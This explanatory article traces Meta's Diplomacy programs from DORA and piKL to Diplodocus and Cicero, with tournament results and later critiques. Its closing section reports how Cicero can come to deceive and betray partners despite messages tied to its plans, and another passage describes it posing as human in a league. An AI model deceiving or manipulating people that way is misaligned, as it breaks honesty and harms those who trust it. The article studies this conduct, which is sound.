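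A single SearchBot did very badly among six copies of DORA, when it should have done well if DORA were simply weak. The two training runs are even stronger evidence, because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Germany has one in the Ruhr, and they want to take Belgium from a single English defender. The attack succeeds if France moves and Germany supports, or if Germany moves and France supports. If both move, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody attacks. Each successful arrangement can be an equilibrium, and self-play can settle on either. A program that has learned one fails among players who use the other, however well it calculates.

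DORA played against people in the 2022 tournament that also tested Diplodocus. It scored 13 per cent over 50 games, slightly less than its human opponents averaged. Three experts reviewed its games without knowing which program had played, and all three found its play weak. One noted that it attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't account for how this would turn them against it.

### piKL: a price on leaving human play

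Imitation alone plays like people but is weaker than the people it imitates. Search is stronger but assumes that other players will behave in ways they often don't. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined the two with a method called piKL. Each power has an *anchor policy* τ, learned from human games, and looks for the policy π that maximises

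(average value under π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here λ sets the price of moving away from the anchor. If *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, the best policy is

π(*a*) proportional to τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80 per cent of the time, so the anchor probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The actions' values are 0 and 0.1, which makes the second worth an extra ten percentage points of the final score. The first action has a weight of 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 for any λ, but the second action's weight depends on λ.

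| λ | Weight of the second action | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × exp(0.1) = 0.221 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 × exp(1) = 0.544 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 × exp(10) = 4,405 | 0.0002 |

At λ = 1 the policy is almost the same as the human one, and at λ = 0.01 it almost always takes the better action. In Diplomacy the value of an action depends on what the other powers do, so piKL repeats the calculation over many rounds. In each round, every power picks an action from its current policy, updates its average value for each alternative and applies the formula again. An extra term slows the early changes and shrinks over time.

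The formula has the same form as the fixed point of magnetic mirror descent, with the anchor in place of the magnet. Unlike Ataraxos's magnet, which contained no information about good play, piKL's anchor describes how people play.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent higher than unregularized search and was about 6 per cent better at predicting people. Staying a little closer to human play therefore made the program stronger, presumably because it planned against more realistic opponents. But the gain in strength was small. In games among a mixed pool of programs, piKL scored 32.9 per cent, and a similar search without the penalty scored 31.3. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29 per cent of human orders.

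### Diplodocus: a range of players

piKL uses a single λ both to model other players and to choose the program's own moves. A high value describes people better, including their mistakes, but a low value gives the program better moves. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore separated the two uses in Diplodocus. When it plans, Diplodocus assumes each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, and draws a new value in every round. It then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001.

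In the two-action example, a player with λ = 0.1 takes the inferior first action 60 per cent of the time, and the other three types almost never do. Diplodocus would therefore give the inferior action a probability of about 15 per cent. A model with λ fixed at 0.01 would give it almost no probability, and a program relying on that model could be badly unprepared for an ordinary human mistake.

Diplodocus trains much like DORA, but it calculates each turn's policies with this version of piKL and keeps the human anchor fixed throughout. Its value function therefore learns what positions are worth when the players are strong but still play recognisably like people. On the first turn of a game, Diplodocus uses higher values of λ, which makes its openings more varied and closer to human openings.

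The researchers trained Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. During games, both versions used the settings described above.

### The tournament

The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and played 200 games, each with six people and one program. They knew a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to collude. Four programs played 50 games each, including BRBot, which had learned the best response to an imitation of human play. The table ranks the programs by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games.

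| Program | Rank | Elo | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% | 3 |

The best-ranked person came second, averaging 25 per cent over 13 games, with a standard error of 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The results support calling it expert-level but not superhuman, and they don't clearly separate it from BRBot either. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, nearly three standard errors, so luck is a much less likely explanation. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which may have affected the scores.

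Diplodocus had a clearer lead in games between programs. Its two versions scored 29 and 28 per cent, while BRBot scored 18 and DORA 13, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. But five of the eight programs in the opposing pool used the same planning method as Diplodocus, so they may have been good partners for it.

The three experts who reviewed the games each named a Diplodocus version as the strongest program and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. Two considered Diplodocus-Low the best of the four programs, while the third called it very weak because it abandoned its own territory for doubtful adventures.

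### Moves that people avoid

Those adventures show that Diplodocus did not simply imitate people, despite the anchor. At λ = 0.0001, a 0.1-percentage-point advantage in expected score multiplies the odds of an action by exp(10), or about 22,000. So the program can choose orders that people almost never give, provided they are among its candidates.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for Diplomacy with messages. Playing Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most players controlling France did not attack because they did not regard a German fleet as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up all its home territory, which left it unable to build new units. It later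 recaptured the territory and finished in a very strong position.

Diplodocus could also use human signals against people. Playing Italy, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which is normally an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

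When under attack, Zijlstra now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia instead of putting his home centres first. He suspects the full German opening would improve his average, but he still avoids it because it makes the whole game depend on one alliance. One expert's recollections can't show how often such plans worked, but these fit what the reviewers saw in the tournament games.

### Why Stratego could do without human games

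Sokota and colleagues could train Ataraxos without human games because Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game. In such games, any equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent, so training can settle on any equilibrium and doesn't need to account for how people play.

Diplomacy offers no such protection, because the value of a support order depends on whether the other player makes the matching move. Whether Germany or France should lead the attack on Belgium may be a matter of custom, which a program can't work out from the rules.

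DORA's two experiments come close to isolating why self-play does worse in seven-power Diplomacy. The map, orders and learning method were essentially the same in both, but self-play produced a superhuman player in the two-power game and a mediocre one in the seven-power game. The number of players can't be the whole explanation, since Pluribus learned six-player poker without human games, though poker players, unlike Diplomacy players, don't need partners.

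Starting from human games and then training through self-play was also not enough. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA starting from human policies and values, but its play drifted away from human play as training went on. It scored 15 per cent in the pool of programs, compared with 13 per cent for the original DORA. Another version, which kept drawing candidate orders from the original human policy during its training games, scored 20 per cent. Diplodocus, which also kept its planning close to the human policy, scored almost 30 per cent.

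Human data may not always be necessary, because a better method than DORA might find conventions that people can follow. A program could also learn by playing with people instead of studying their past games, but it would still be collecting human data. Later programs continued to build on human knowledge. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, describes a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy.

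## Cicero: joining a language model to a planner

Diplodocus could communicate only through its orders. In full-press Diplomacy, the usual form of the game, players also negotiate in private messages before each set of orders. Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, was the first program to play this form at human level. Over 40 games in an online league, it averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. The opponents did not know they were facing a program.

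A planner much like the one in Diplodocus chooses Cicero's moves, and a language model writes its messages. The two parts connect through the *intent*, a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Noam Brown, who helped design Cicero, says in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that the program did better the more strategy the team took away from the language model.

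### One turn of negotiation

During the negotiation period, Cicero repeats a cycle that Meta (2022) outlines in its announcement:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's conversations, and predicts what each player will order.
2. The planner shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit each player, then looks for Cicero's best response to them.
3. Cicero chooses an intent for its next message, made up of its own planned orders and a set of orders for the recipient.
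4. The language model writes several candidate messages to fit the intent.
5. Filters reject candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give away too much, and Cicero sends one of the others.

Cicero recalculates its plans whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it submits the orders from its latest plan.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, gives an example of how much difference a reply can make. Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a war with England that benefits neither side. It offers to end the war so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy.

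Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero then predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It sends its fleet back as agreed and begins to move its armies away from the coast.

If England replies that it cannot trust France after they have fought all game, Cicero predicts a probability of about 90 per cent that England will attack. Cicero then leaves its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh with its fleet.

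England might also try to exploit the offer by agreeing to leave the Channel only if France pulls its armies back from Kiel and Holland. The planner calculates that pulling them back would leave France too vulnerable, so Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend the coast.

### Labelling 12.9 million messages

The researchers obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included messages between players, 12.9 million in total. They took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating. During play, Cicero always gives the model the highest rating category so that the model imitates the better players.

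A model trained only in this way would write the kind of messages people write, regardless of the planner's output. To make it follow a plan, the researchers had to show it the plan behind each message during training, but the players had never recorded their plans. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if neither sent another message.

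The orders players gave at the end of a turn are a poor substitute for the plans their messages conveyed, because a player may have lied or changed plans after a later message. Labels based on those orders would have taught the model to promise support when the planned move was an attack.

The researchers therefore trained a separate network, the intent model, to work out the orders from the conversation. They wanted it to learn only from turns in which players had done what they said. The data had no labels for lies, but deceived players tend to complain. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the researchers used a dialogue model to estimate the probability that the next turn would open with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn", then removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest estimates.

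To label a message, the researchers cut off the conversation after it and added two made-up messages, one from each player, confirming that they had entered their orders. The intent model then predicted the orders as if the players had finished negotiating. For example, England asks whether France would like the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England offers to support the move. The army stays in Belgium with English support in the label for England's question, but moves to Holland in the label for England's offer.

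The researchers checked the method on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The percentages measure how often the predicted orders included the ones in the message.

| Intent model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With invented confirmations added | 93% |
| Trained only on turns judged truthful | 97% |

Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. Training only on truthful turns corrected about eight of the 194 messages, fewer than either of the other two changes did.

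With these labels, the language model learned what people write when they have a particular plan in mind, so the planner could steer it by supplying the plan. In one position where Cicero played England, the model was given an intent in which England took Belgium, and it asked France to support the English army. When the intent had France taking Belgium, the model offered France support instead. The intents also contained only legal moves, so the language model did not have to learn most of the rules.

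### What to propose

Cicero's half of the intent is always the orders it currently plans to give. This makes its messages honest when it writes them, though it may change its plans afterwards. Brown told Popular Science that earlier, more deceptive versions did quite poorly. Other researchers later tested how honest Cicero was in practice.

Honesty puts Cicero at a disadvantage when it is planning an attack, because a message based on the plan may warn the victim. People also rarely announce such plans truthfully, so the language model's training data contained few examples of hostile intents, and the model handled them less reliably. Some of the filters are meant to catch the messages that result from these problems.

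For the recipient's half, Cicero considers only sets of orders that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable set under each of two models. One is the planner's prediction, which favours orders that the recipient is expected to give or would benefit from. The other predicts what a person would be likely to discuss at that point. From the sets that pass, Cicero picks the one that would help it most, so its proposals are self-interested but should still make sense to the recipient.

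### How messages enter the plan

The planner uses variants of piKL, the method that kept Diplodocus close to human play. The main difference is that Cicero's anchor policy depends on messages as well as the board. If a player promises support, the anchor policy gives that support a higher probability before planning begins.

A program that only followed the anchor policy would be easy to manipulate. In one position, the policy gave a 94 per cent probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship it to Belgium, although the two had made no such agreement, and the probability of a move to Belgium rose to 85 per cent. In human games, such thanks almost always follow a real agreement, so the network treated the message as evidence of one.

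The planner prevents this by taking the value of the moves into account. When Cicero chooses its own orders, it maximises

(expected score) + 0.003 · ln(probability under the anchor policy)

Suppose the anchor policy gives a move to Belgium a probability of 85 per cent and a move to Norway 15 per cent. The second term then favours Belgium by 0.003 × ln(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005. Cicero still goes to Norway if its expected final score there is more than about half a percentage point higher than in Belgium.

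Cicero predicts whether another player will keep a promise by weighing what the conversation suggests against what the player would gain, with no separate test for lying. Suppose England promises to withdraw, and the anchor policy puts the chance of an attack at only 10 per cent, but attacking would be worth an extra five percentage points to England. Like Diplodocus, Cicero allows for different kinds of player by using several values of λ, here six between 0.001 and 0.3. An England with λ = 0.3 attacks 12 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 0.001 attacks almost every time. The average over all six is about 60 per cent. If the anchor policy had put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent without the promise, the average would have been 83 per cent, so the promise makes an attack seem less likely but still leaves Cicero reason to prepare for one.

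### Conversations Cicero cannot see

When Cicero plays Italy and discusses an attack with Austria, its prediction of France's orders should not change, because France has not seen the messages. Cicero therefore runs the planner separately for each opponent, using only its conversation with that player. In each run, a faster policy that ignores messages supplies the orders of the other five players.

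These separate predictions do not account for agreements between the other players. For example, Germany may have promised to support a French army into one of two provinces, the Ruhr or Munich. If Cicero gives each player a 50 per cent chance of choosing each province, independent predictions would have them choosing different provinces half the time, even though players who have talked would nearly always choose the same one.

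To correct this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions. It gives more weight to combinations that are more likely under a joint policy, which covers all seven players at once, than they would be if the players chose independently. Suppose that under the joint policy, France and Germany choose the same province 96 per cent of the time, with the Ruhr and Munich equally likely. Each matching combination has a probability of 48 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for independent choices, so its weight is 0.48/0.25 = 1.92. Each mismatch has a probability of 2 per cent, so its weight is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08.

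If France's messages to Cicero now suggest an 80 per cent chance of a move to the Ruhr, reweighting the combinations raises the probability that Germany will support that move from 50 to about 78 per cent. Cicero's conversation with France therefore also changes its prediction for Germany.

Because simulating conversations during self-play would have taken a very large amount of compute, the researchers started the joint policy from a network trained to predict the orders of all seven players together. People who coordinate in private give matching orders, so the network could learn which orders go together without reading any messages. The researchers then improved the policy and a value function through self-play, while keeping play close to how humans play.

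Against six programs that coordinated their orders, a program using this value function scored 55 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when it used one trained by Diplodocus's method. Against programs that chose their orders independently, it scored 22 per cent with this value function and 26 per cent with the one trained by Diplodocus's method. Training for coordination therefore helps only when the other players coordinate, as people do in full-press games.

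### Filtering the messages

Even when it was given an intent to follow, the language model often contradicted its earlier messages or referred to moves that had never happened. Cicero sent well over a hundred messages per game, and a single absurd one could lose it an ally, so its designers built three main filters to screen them.

| Filter | Test result | Effect in league games |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | caught 83% of nonsensical messages | rejected 53% of candidates |
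| Contradiction of the intent | caught 65% of contradictions | rejected 19% of candidates |
| Strategic value | experts preferred the accepted message 62% of the time | not reported |

The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers, networks trained to distinguish real human messages from corrupted ones. The researchers made the corrupted messages by swapping the names of places or powers, removing parts of the preceding conversation, or hiding half of a message and having a weaker model fill in the gaps. Some classifiers specialise in errors with numbers, negations or explanations. The filter rejects a candidate message if any classifier rates it likely enough to be nonsense.

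Such a filter could easily favour dull messages, since "ok" is almost never wrong. On the test messages, the filter reduced the median length by 7.3 per cent, but by only 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters, so the designers seem to have avoided most of this problem.

The second filter uses a model that predicts orders from conversation. If sending a message would lower the probability the model assigns to Cicero's planned orders, the message probably contradicts the plan. Only 20 of the 1,013 test messages were real contradictions, and the filter caught 13 of them, so the 65 per cent detection rate comes from a small sample. The filter also rejected 24 per cent of the non-contradictory messages, or roughly 240. These rejections probably did little harm. A Diplomacy expert who examined the rejected messages in five self-play games found that most were not clear contradictions,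 but that the dialogue was better without them.

The third filter is meant to stop Cicero from giving away its plans. For each of eight candidate messages, it predicts how the recipient would respond and what score Cicero could then expect from its planned orders. If the scores differ enough, Cicero drops the worst three messages and chooses at random from the rest. The designers set the threshold so that this happens about 15 per cent of the time. They wanted to prevent serious blunders without restricting the conversation too much, so they did not have Cicero pick the highest-scoring message.

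Simpler rules block repeated messages, offensive language and about 100 words or phrases on subjects that Cicero has no information about, such as time zones and previous games. People often discuss these subjects on webDiplomacy, so the language model had learned to mention them.

### Deciding when to write

Another network predicts whether a person would write to a given player at a given moment. Brown and colleagues found that Cicero would have sent too few messages if it had imitated the average player, since the top 5 per cent of players send almost 2.5 times as many per turn as the average. They added rules that make Cicero try to contact every player on each turn of the first two years, and later whenever its plan involves cooperating with someone.

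The league allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. The researchers therefore ran each conversation on a separate machine and used another to update the orders. Each machine had eight graphics processors. A conversation could be slightly out of date relative to the others, but without separate machines, constant interruptions might have kept Cicero from finishing any message.

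### Did the intents improve the messages?

Two expert players from the research team compared messages from three versions of the language model in 126 positions, without knowing which version had produced each message. The table gives the percentage of messages that met each standard before any filtering.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
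|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

"High quality" meant notably good compared with what an average person would write. Information about the game improved consistency with the board the most. Adding the intent made only four more messages consistent with the board, but 12 more consistent with the plan. The experts chose the positions because they were interesting, so these percentages may differ in ordinary play. Even the full version contradicted the board about one time in eight, which helps explain why Cicero needed such strict filters.

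Better messages do not necessarily win more games, and the researchers could not tell from their simulations whether they did. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent. It scored 35.5 per cent without intents and with all filters switched off, and a version that wrote about four times as many messages scored 50.4 per cent. In human games, players who send frequent friendly messages usually behave in a friendly way, so the imitators cooperated with whichever player wrote most, regardless of content.

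The simulations are more informative about planning. When the researchers replaced the value function from self-play with one learned only from human games, Cicero's score fell from 32.0 to 25.8 per cent. They did not test a silent version, or one without intents, against people. Posting as MetaAI_Official in a Reddit question-and-answer session, the team explained that such versions would probably have frustrated the other players and been quickly recognised as AI. As *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out, *Human-level play* therefore does not show whether Cicero's success came from language or strategy.

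### The league

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people. The league included newcomers and players who had done well in other tournaments. If nobody had won by the end of game year 1908, the game ended and the players shared the score as in a draw.

The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so Cicero's average of 25.8 leaves an average of 12.4 for each of its six opponents. A fairer comparison is with an equal share, 14.3 per cent. Scores vary greatly between games, and judging by the no-press tournament, an average over 40 games has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Cicero's lead of 11.5 points over an equal share is about two and a half times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

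Cicero ranked fourth of the 46 players with more than one game, which puts it in the top 10 per cent, and second of the 19 with at least five. The player who ranked first of those 19 averaged 35.1 per cent over 11 games. Among all 83 players, Cicero came tenth, but six of the nine above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, though that tournament ranked players by their best three games. These results support calling Cicero a strong player in this league, but not a superhuman one.

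The league's fixed end date may have affected the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it favoured Cicero. One of Cicero's designers replied that ending games in 1908 had probably hurt the program, because it was good at endgames. The league played no games with a later end date, so its results can't settle the question.

Cicero's orders also provide some evidence that it used its conversations. Cicero supported a move that another player made, or made a move that another player supported, an average of 2.6 times per game. The average would have been 2.1 if Cicero had kept to the orders it would have given before exchanging any messages each turn. Human players coordinated more often, averaging 3.5.

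### Keeping the program's identity secret

WebDiplomacy tells users that the site takes part in AI research and that they may meet programs in certain kinds of game. But the researchers did not tell the league's players that one of their opponents was a program. They wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected players to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier no-press experiment, some participants had tried to identify the program to attack it.

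Players could not see one another's usernames during a game. No in-game message suggested that anyone thought Cicero was a program, though one player expressed suspicion about one of its accounts in a post-game chat. According to MetaAI_Official, the team considered having a person write Cicero's messages in post-game chats but decided this would be faking it.

After the experiments, the researchers told all the participants that an AI had been playing and asked for permission to publish their conversations. The secrecy made the league a better test of how Cicero negotiates with people who think it is human, but because of it the results do not show how well Cicero would do if everyone knew it was an AI.

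### The designers' own reservations

Some mistakes got past the filters. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move a unit to Venice. It later objected to the move, and Italy had to point out that Cicero had suggested it. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors did not expose Cicero as an AI in the league because players had little time and people sometimes make similar mistakes.

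The team originally planned to use games with 24 hours per turn, but each game can take months, so it could not have collected enough results. People write longer messages in the slower games and have more time to question anything odd. Cicero could then make a second mistake while trying to explain the first, so its results with five-minute turns may not carry over to slower games.

Cicero's models usually receive only the last few turns of messages, so a promise or betrayal from early in the game may no longer be in their input.

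The planner accounts only for how messages affect the current turn, so it cannot calculate whether keeping a promise might secure an ally later, even if that weakens Cicero's position now. The intents are also limited because they consist only of moves. Cicero can ask questions or give reasons when its language model imitates people who do so, but the planner cannot select a useful question to ask, or select which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

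## Did Cicero win by talking?

Cicero's league score reflects both its orders and its messages, and its designers never tested a silent version against people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of orders and messages, and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and that people were better at persuasion. Other critics have argued that the league's format suited a program, and that Cicero was less honest than Meta claimed.

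### Talking to copies of itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. In a third of the games, the three wrote freely, as Cicero normally does. In another third, only messages about game actions got through. In the rest, they sent random messages from old games between humans, matched to the sender, recipient and year but not to the position on the board.

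The researchers then estimated how the kind of message and the power played affected the number of supply centres held at the end of a game. The copies limited to game actions did best, finishing with 0.2 more centres than those sending random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

The gain of 0.2 comes from a comparison with sending irrelevant messages, not with sending none. The interval also includes a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be large enough to be useful. A power holds 4.9 centres on average when all 34 are taken, so 0.9 would be almost a fifth more.

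Games among copies are also a poor guide to negotiation with people. Copies share a planner and a model of human play, so they can often predict one another's moves without messages. A person might also abandon an ally who writes nonsense. How much messages help depends on who receives them, and in Meta's simulations, where the other six programs imitated people, a version of Cicero that wrote about four times as many messages scored far higher. A better test would limit Cicero's messages in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games but left them for future work.

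### Two dozen games with people

The researchers did test the full Cicero against people. They recruited players from online Diplomacy forums for 24 games and paid them at least $70 for about three hours. The players knew they would face a program. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats, 99 of 168 overall. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league.

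Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. With 59 per cent of the seats, the copies would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good, and they would have won 20 or more only about once in a hundred such series. They also averaged more supply centres than people with every power:

| Power | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
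| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people kept up when playing Italy because Italy has to coordinate its fleets and armies carefully, which matters less for Austria. But Turkey starts with the same mix of units as Italy, and people did almost as badly with it as with Austria. Some of these averages also come from very few games. People played England only five times, for example. The copies probably did play better than the people, though part of their success may have come from understanding one another's moves.

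### Measuring promises and persuasion

Before each negotiation, human players entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers took Cicero's plans from its logs. People also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. To compare messages with orders, the researchers trained a parser on 8,878 hand-annotated passages that extracted the moves players promised or proposed.

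For example, England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden. Germany had planned to move it to the North Sea, but agrees. If the fleet goes to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany, because the move appears in Germany's final orders but not in its original ones. If the fleet goes anywhere else, Germany has broken a commitment, whatever the reason. Lies are measured separately, and only for people, because only the sender can report an intention to deceive.

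| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it wrote about twice as many messages, roughly 205 per player in each game compared with 107. It therefore broke almost as many commitments per player in each game, 1.3 compared with 1.4 for people. In a check against expert judgement, only about half of the messages that the detector flagged were real broken commitments, and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones. It also cannot detect insincere offers of alliance, which people often made, so the figures probably understate how much people deceived.

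The persuasion measure is more reliable, since it was right in 81 per cent of the cases it flagged. People and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8 per cent of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's.

Part of that gap may come from distrust of programs. People marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They also lied in 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to people. In a survey with 42 responses, 52 per cent disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the programs, and 31 per cent disagreed that they had been able to make plans with other players. Meta (2022) had announced that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other humans. Both findings could be right, because the league's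 players did not know that Cicero was a program.

Although people were suspicious, they correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) explores a possible remedy, using Cicero's estimates of the strength of a position to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

The results support the conclusion that Cicero negotiated less effectively than people but still won. Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, was blunter about Cicero's messages than the paper. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes him as calling them "garbage" when followed over a whole game, because they repeat what Diplomacy players have said before and do not reflect what Cicero is doing. That goes further than the evidence, since Cicero persuaded people about one time in nine, and in the league its conversations changed its orders in ways that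 improved coordination.

### Could people recognise it?

At every turn, people also guessed which of their opponents were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues rate the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of programs that players found. The F-score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and first-time players reached 0.77. They conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist.

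The final score is less impressive than it looks, because most opponents were programs. In a game with three people, each faced four copies of Cicero and two humans. A player who accused everyone would be right two-thirds of the time and find every copy, for an F-score of 0.8. Across the mix of games played, this strategy would average between about 0.76 and 0.81. The score's rise during the game could mean that players learned to tell programs from people, or that they accused more opponents as the game went on. The higher rate of lies to Cicero suggests they could tell the difference at least some of the time, but the F-score alone does not show that they did so reliably.

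### Short turns, anonymity and one-off games

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that Cicero had learned the basics of Diplomacy in a format that hid its weaknesses. With five minutes per turn, people have little time to think and cannot write properly to six opponents. They tend to write at length to allies and become curt with players they are about to attack, which gives the attack away. Cicero can send everyone detailed messages throughout the game. In an article carried by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also thought the short turns favoured computers.

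Mowshowitz's more original argument is that Cicero benefits from its opponents' fear of revenge. It is dangerous to betray a player who might spend the rest of the game punishing you, but carrying out the punishment also hurts the punisher. Cicero rarely retaliates, but opponents in an anonymous game cannot know this, so they treat it as cautiously as they would a person. Cicero therefore gets the same protection as a vengeful player without hurting its own game by retaliating. If people could identify the program, or met it repeatedly, they could betray it whenever that helped them.

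Mowshowitz's main example is a recorded game in which one person played Russia against six copies of Cicero. The player was in serious trouble until he stopped treating his opponents as human and started asking what a bot would do. From then on, he could take any available tactical gain without much fear of revenge.

One of Cicero's designers replied that this was a demonstration, not the setting Cicero was built for. In anonymous games drawn from a large pool of players, people can reasonably expect retaliation from anyone, and Cicero's planner relies on that. It assumes that other players expect Cicero to behave like a typical member of the pool, although Cicero pursues its own score more single-mindedly. If everyone knew which player was the program, the designers would change this assumption, which would make Cicero vary its moves more and be harder to exploit. This explanation implies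 that the version in the league depended on anonymity.

Mowshowitz also called Cicero's tactics mediocre and its strategy lousy. The designer, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, answered that expert players considered both very strong and saw more room for improvement in the dialogue. He also cited Diplodocus's first place in the no-press tournament, where people knew each game included a program. Mowshowitz added a note to his post pointing to these objections.

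Wongkamjan's games support the designer's view on strategy. They also weaken the claim that Cicero needed secrecy and five-minute turns to win, since it kept winning with longer turns against people who expected a program. But the turns were still only ten minutes long, the games were one-offs, and copies of Cicero held most of the seats. Testing Mowshowitz's argument would require a game with one copy of Cicero, six people who know a program is playing, and a day per turn. Nobody has run that test. Mowshowitz did not expect Cicero to do well at a world championship with full-length turns, and Cicero's designers agree that slower games would be harder for it.

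### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner kept Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, another of its designers, said Cicero would never intentionally backstab. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the published games in *AI Deception* and called Cicero "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, a definition that does not require a program to have beliefs or intentions of its own. They consider a commitment honest only if the player is sincere when making it and then keeps it.

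The two sides were partly judging different moments. Cicero's design ties each message to its plan at the time of writing, but it replaces that plan whenever it sends or receives another message. A betrayal can therefore develop from truthful messages:

1. Cicero plans to support England, and its language model turns this plan into an offer of support.
2. Germany proposes a joint attack on England. Cicero recalculates and finds that the attack is now worth more.
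3. Cicero accepts Germany's proposal, which again matches its current plan.
4. Cicero has no rule that makes it warn England. A truthful update would reveal the attack, and the filter for strategic value may reject it.
5. When time runs out, Cicero submits the attack.

Cicero's rule for choosing orders does penalize breaking a promise, but only slightly. Suppose that after Cicero promises support, the anchor policy gives supporting a probability of 95 per cent and attacking 5 per cent. Cicero still attacks if the estimated gain in its final score is more than about 0.9 percentage points, and that estimate leaves out any damage to its relationships in later turns.

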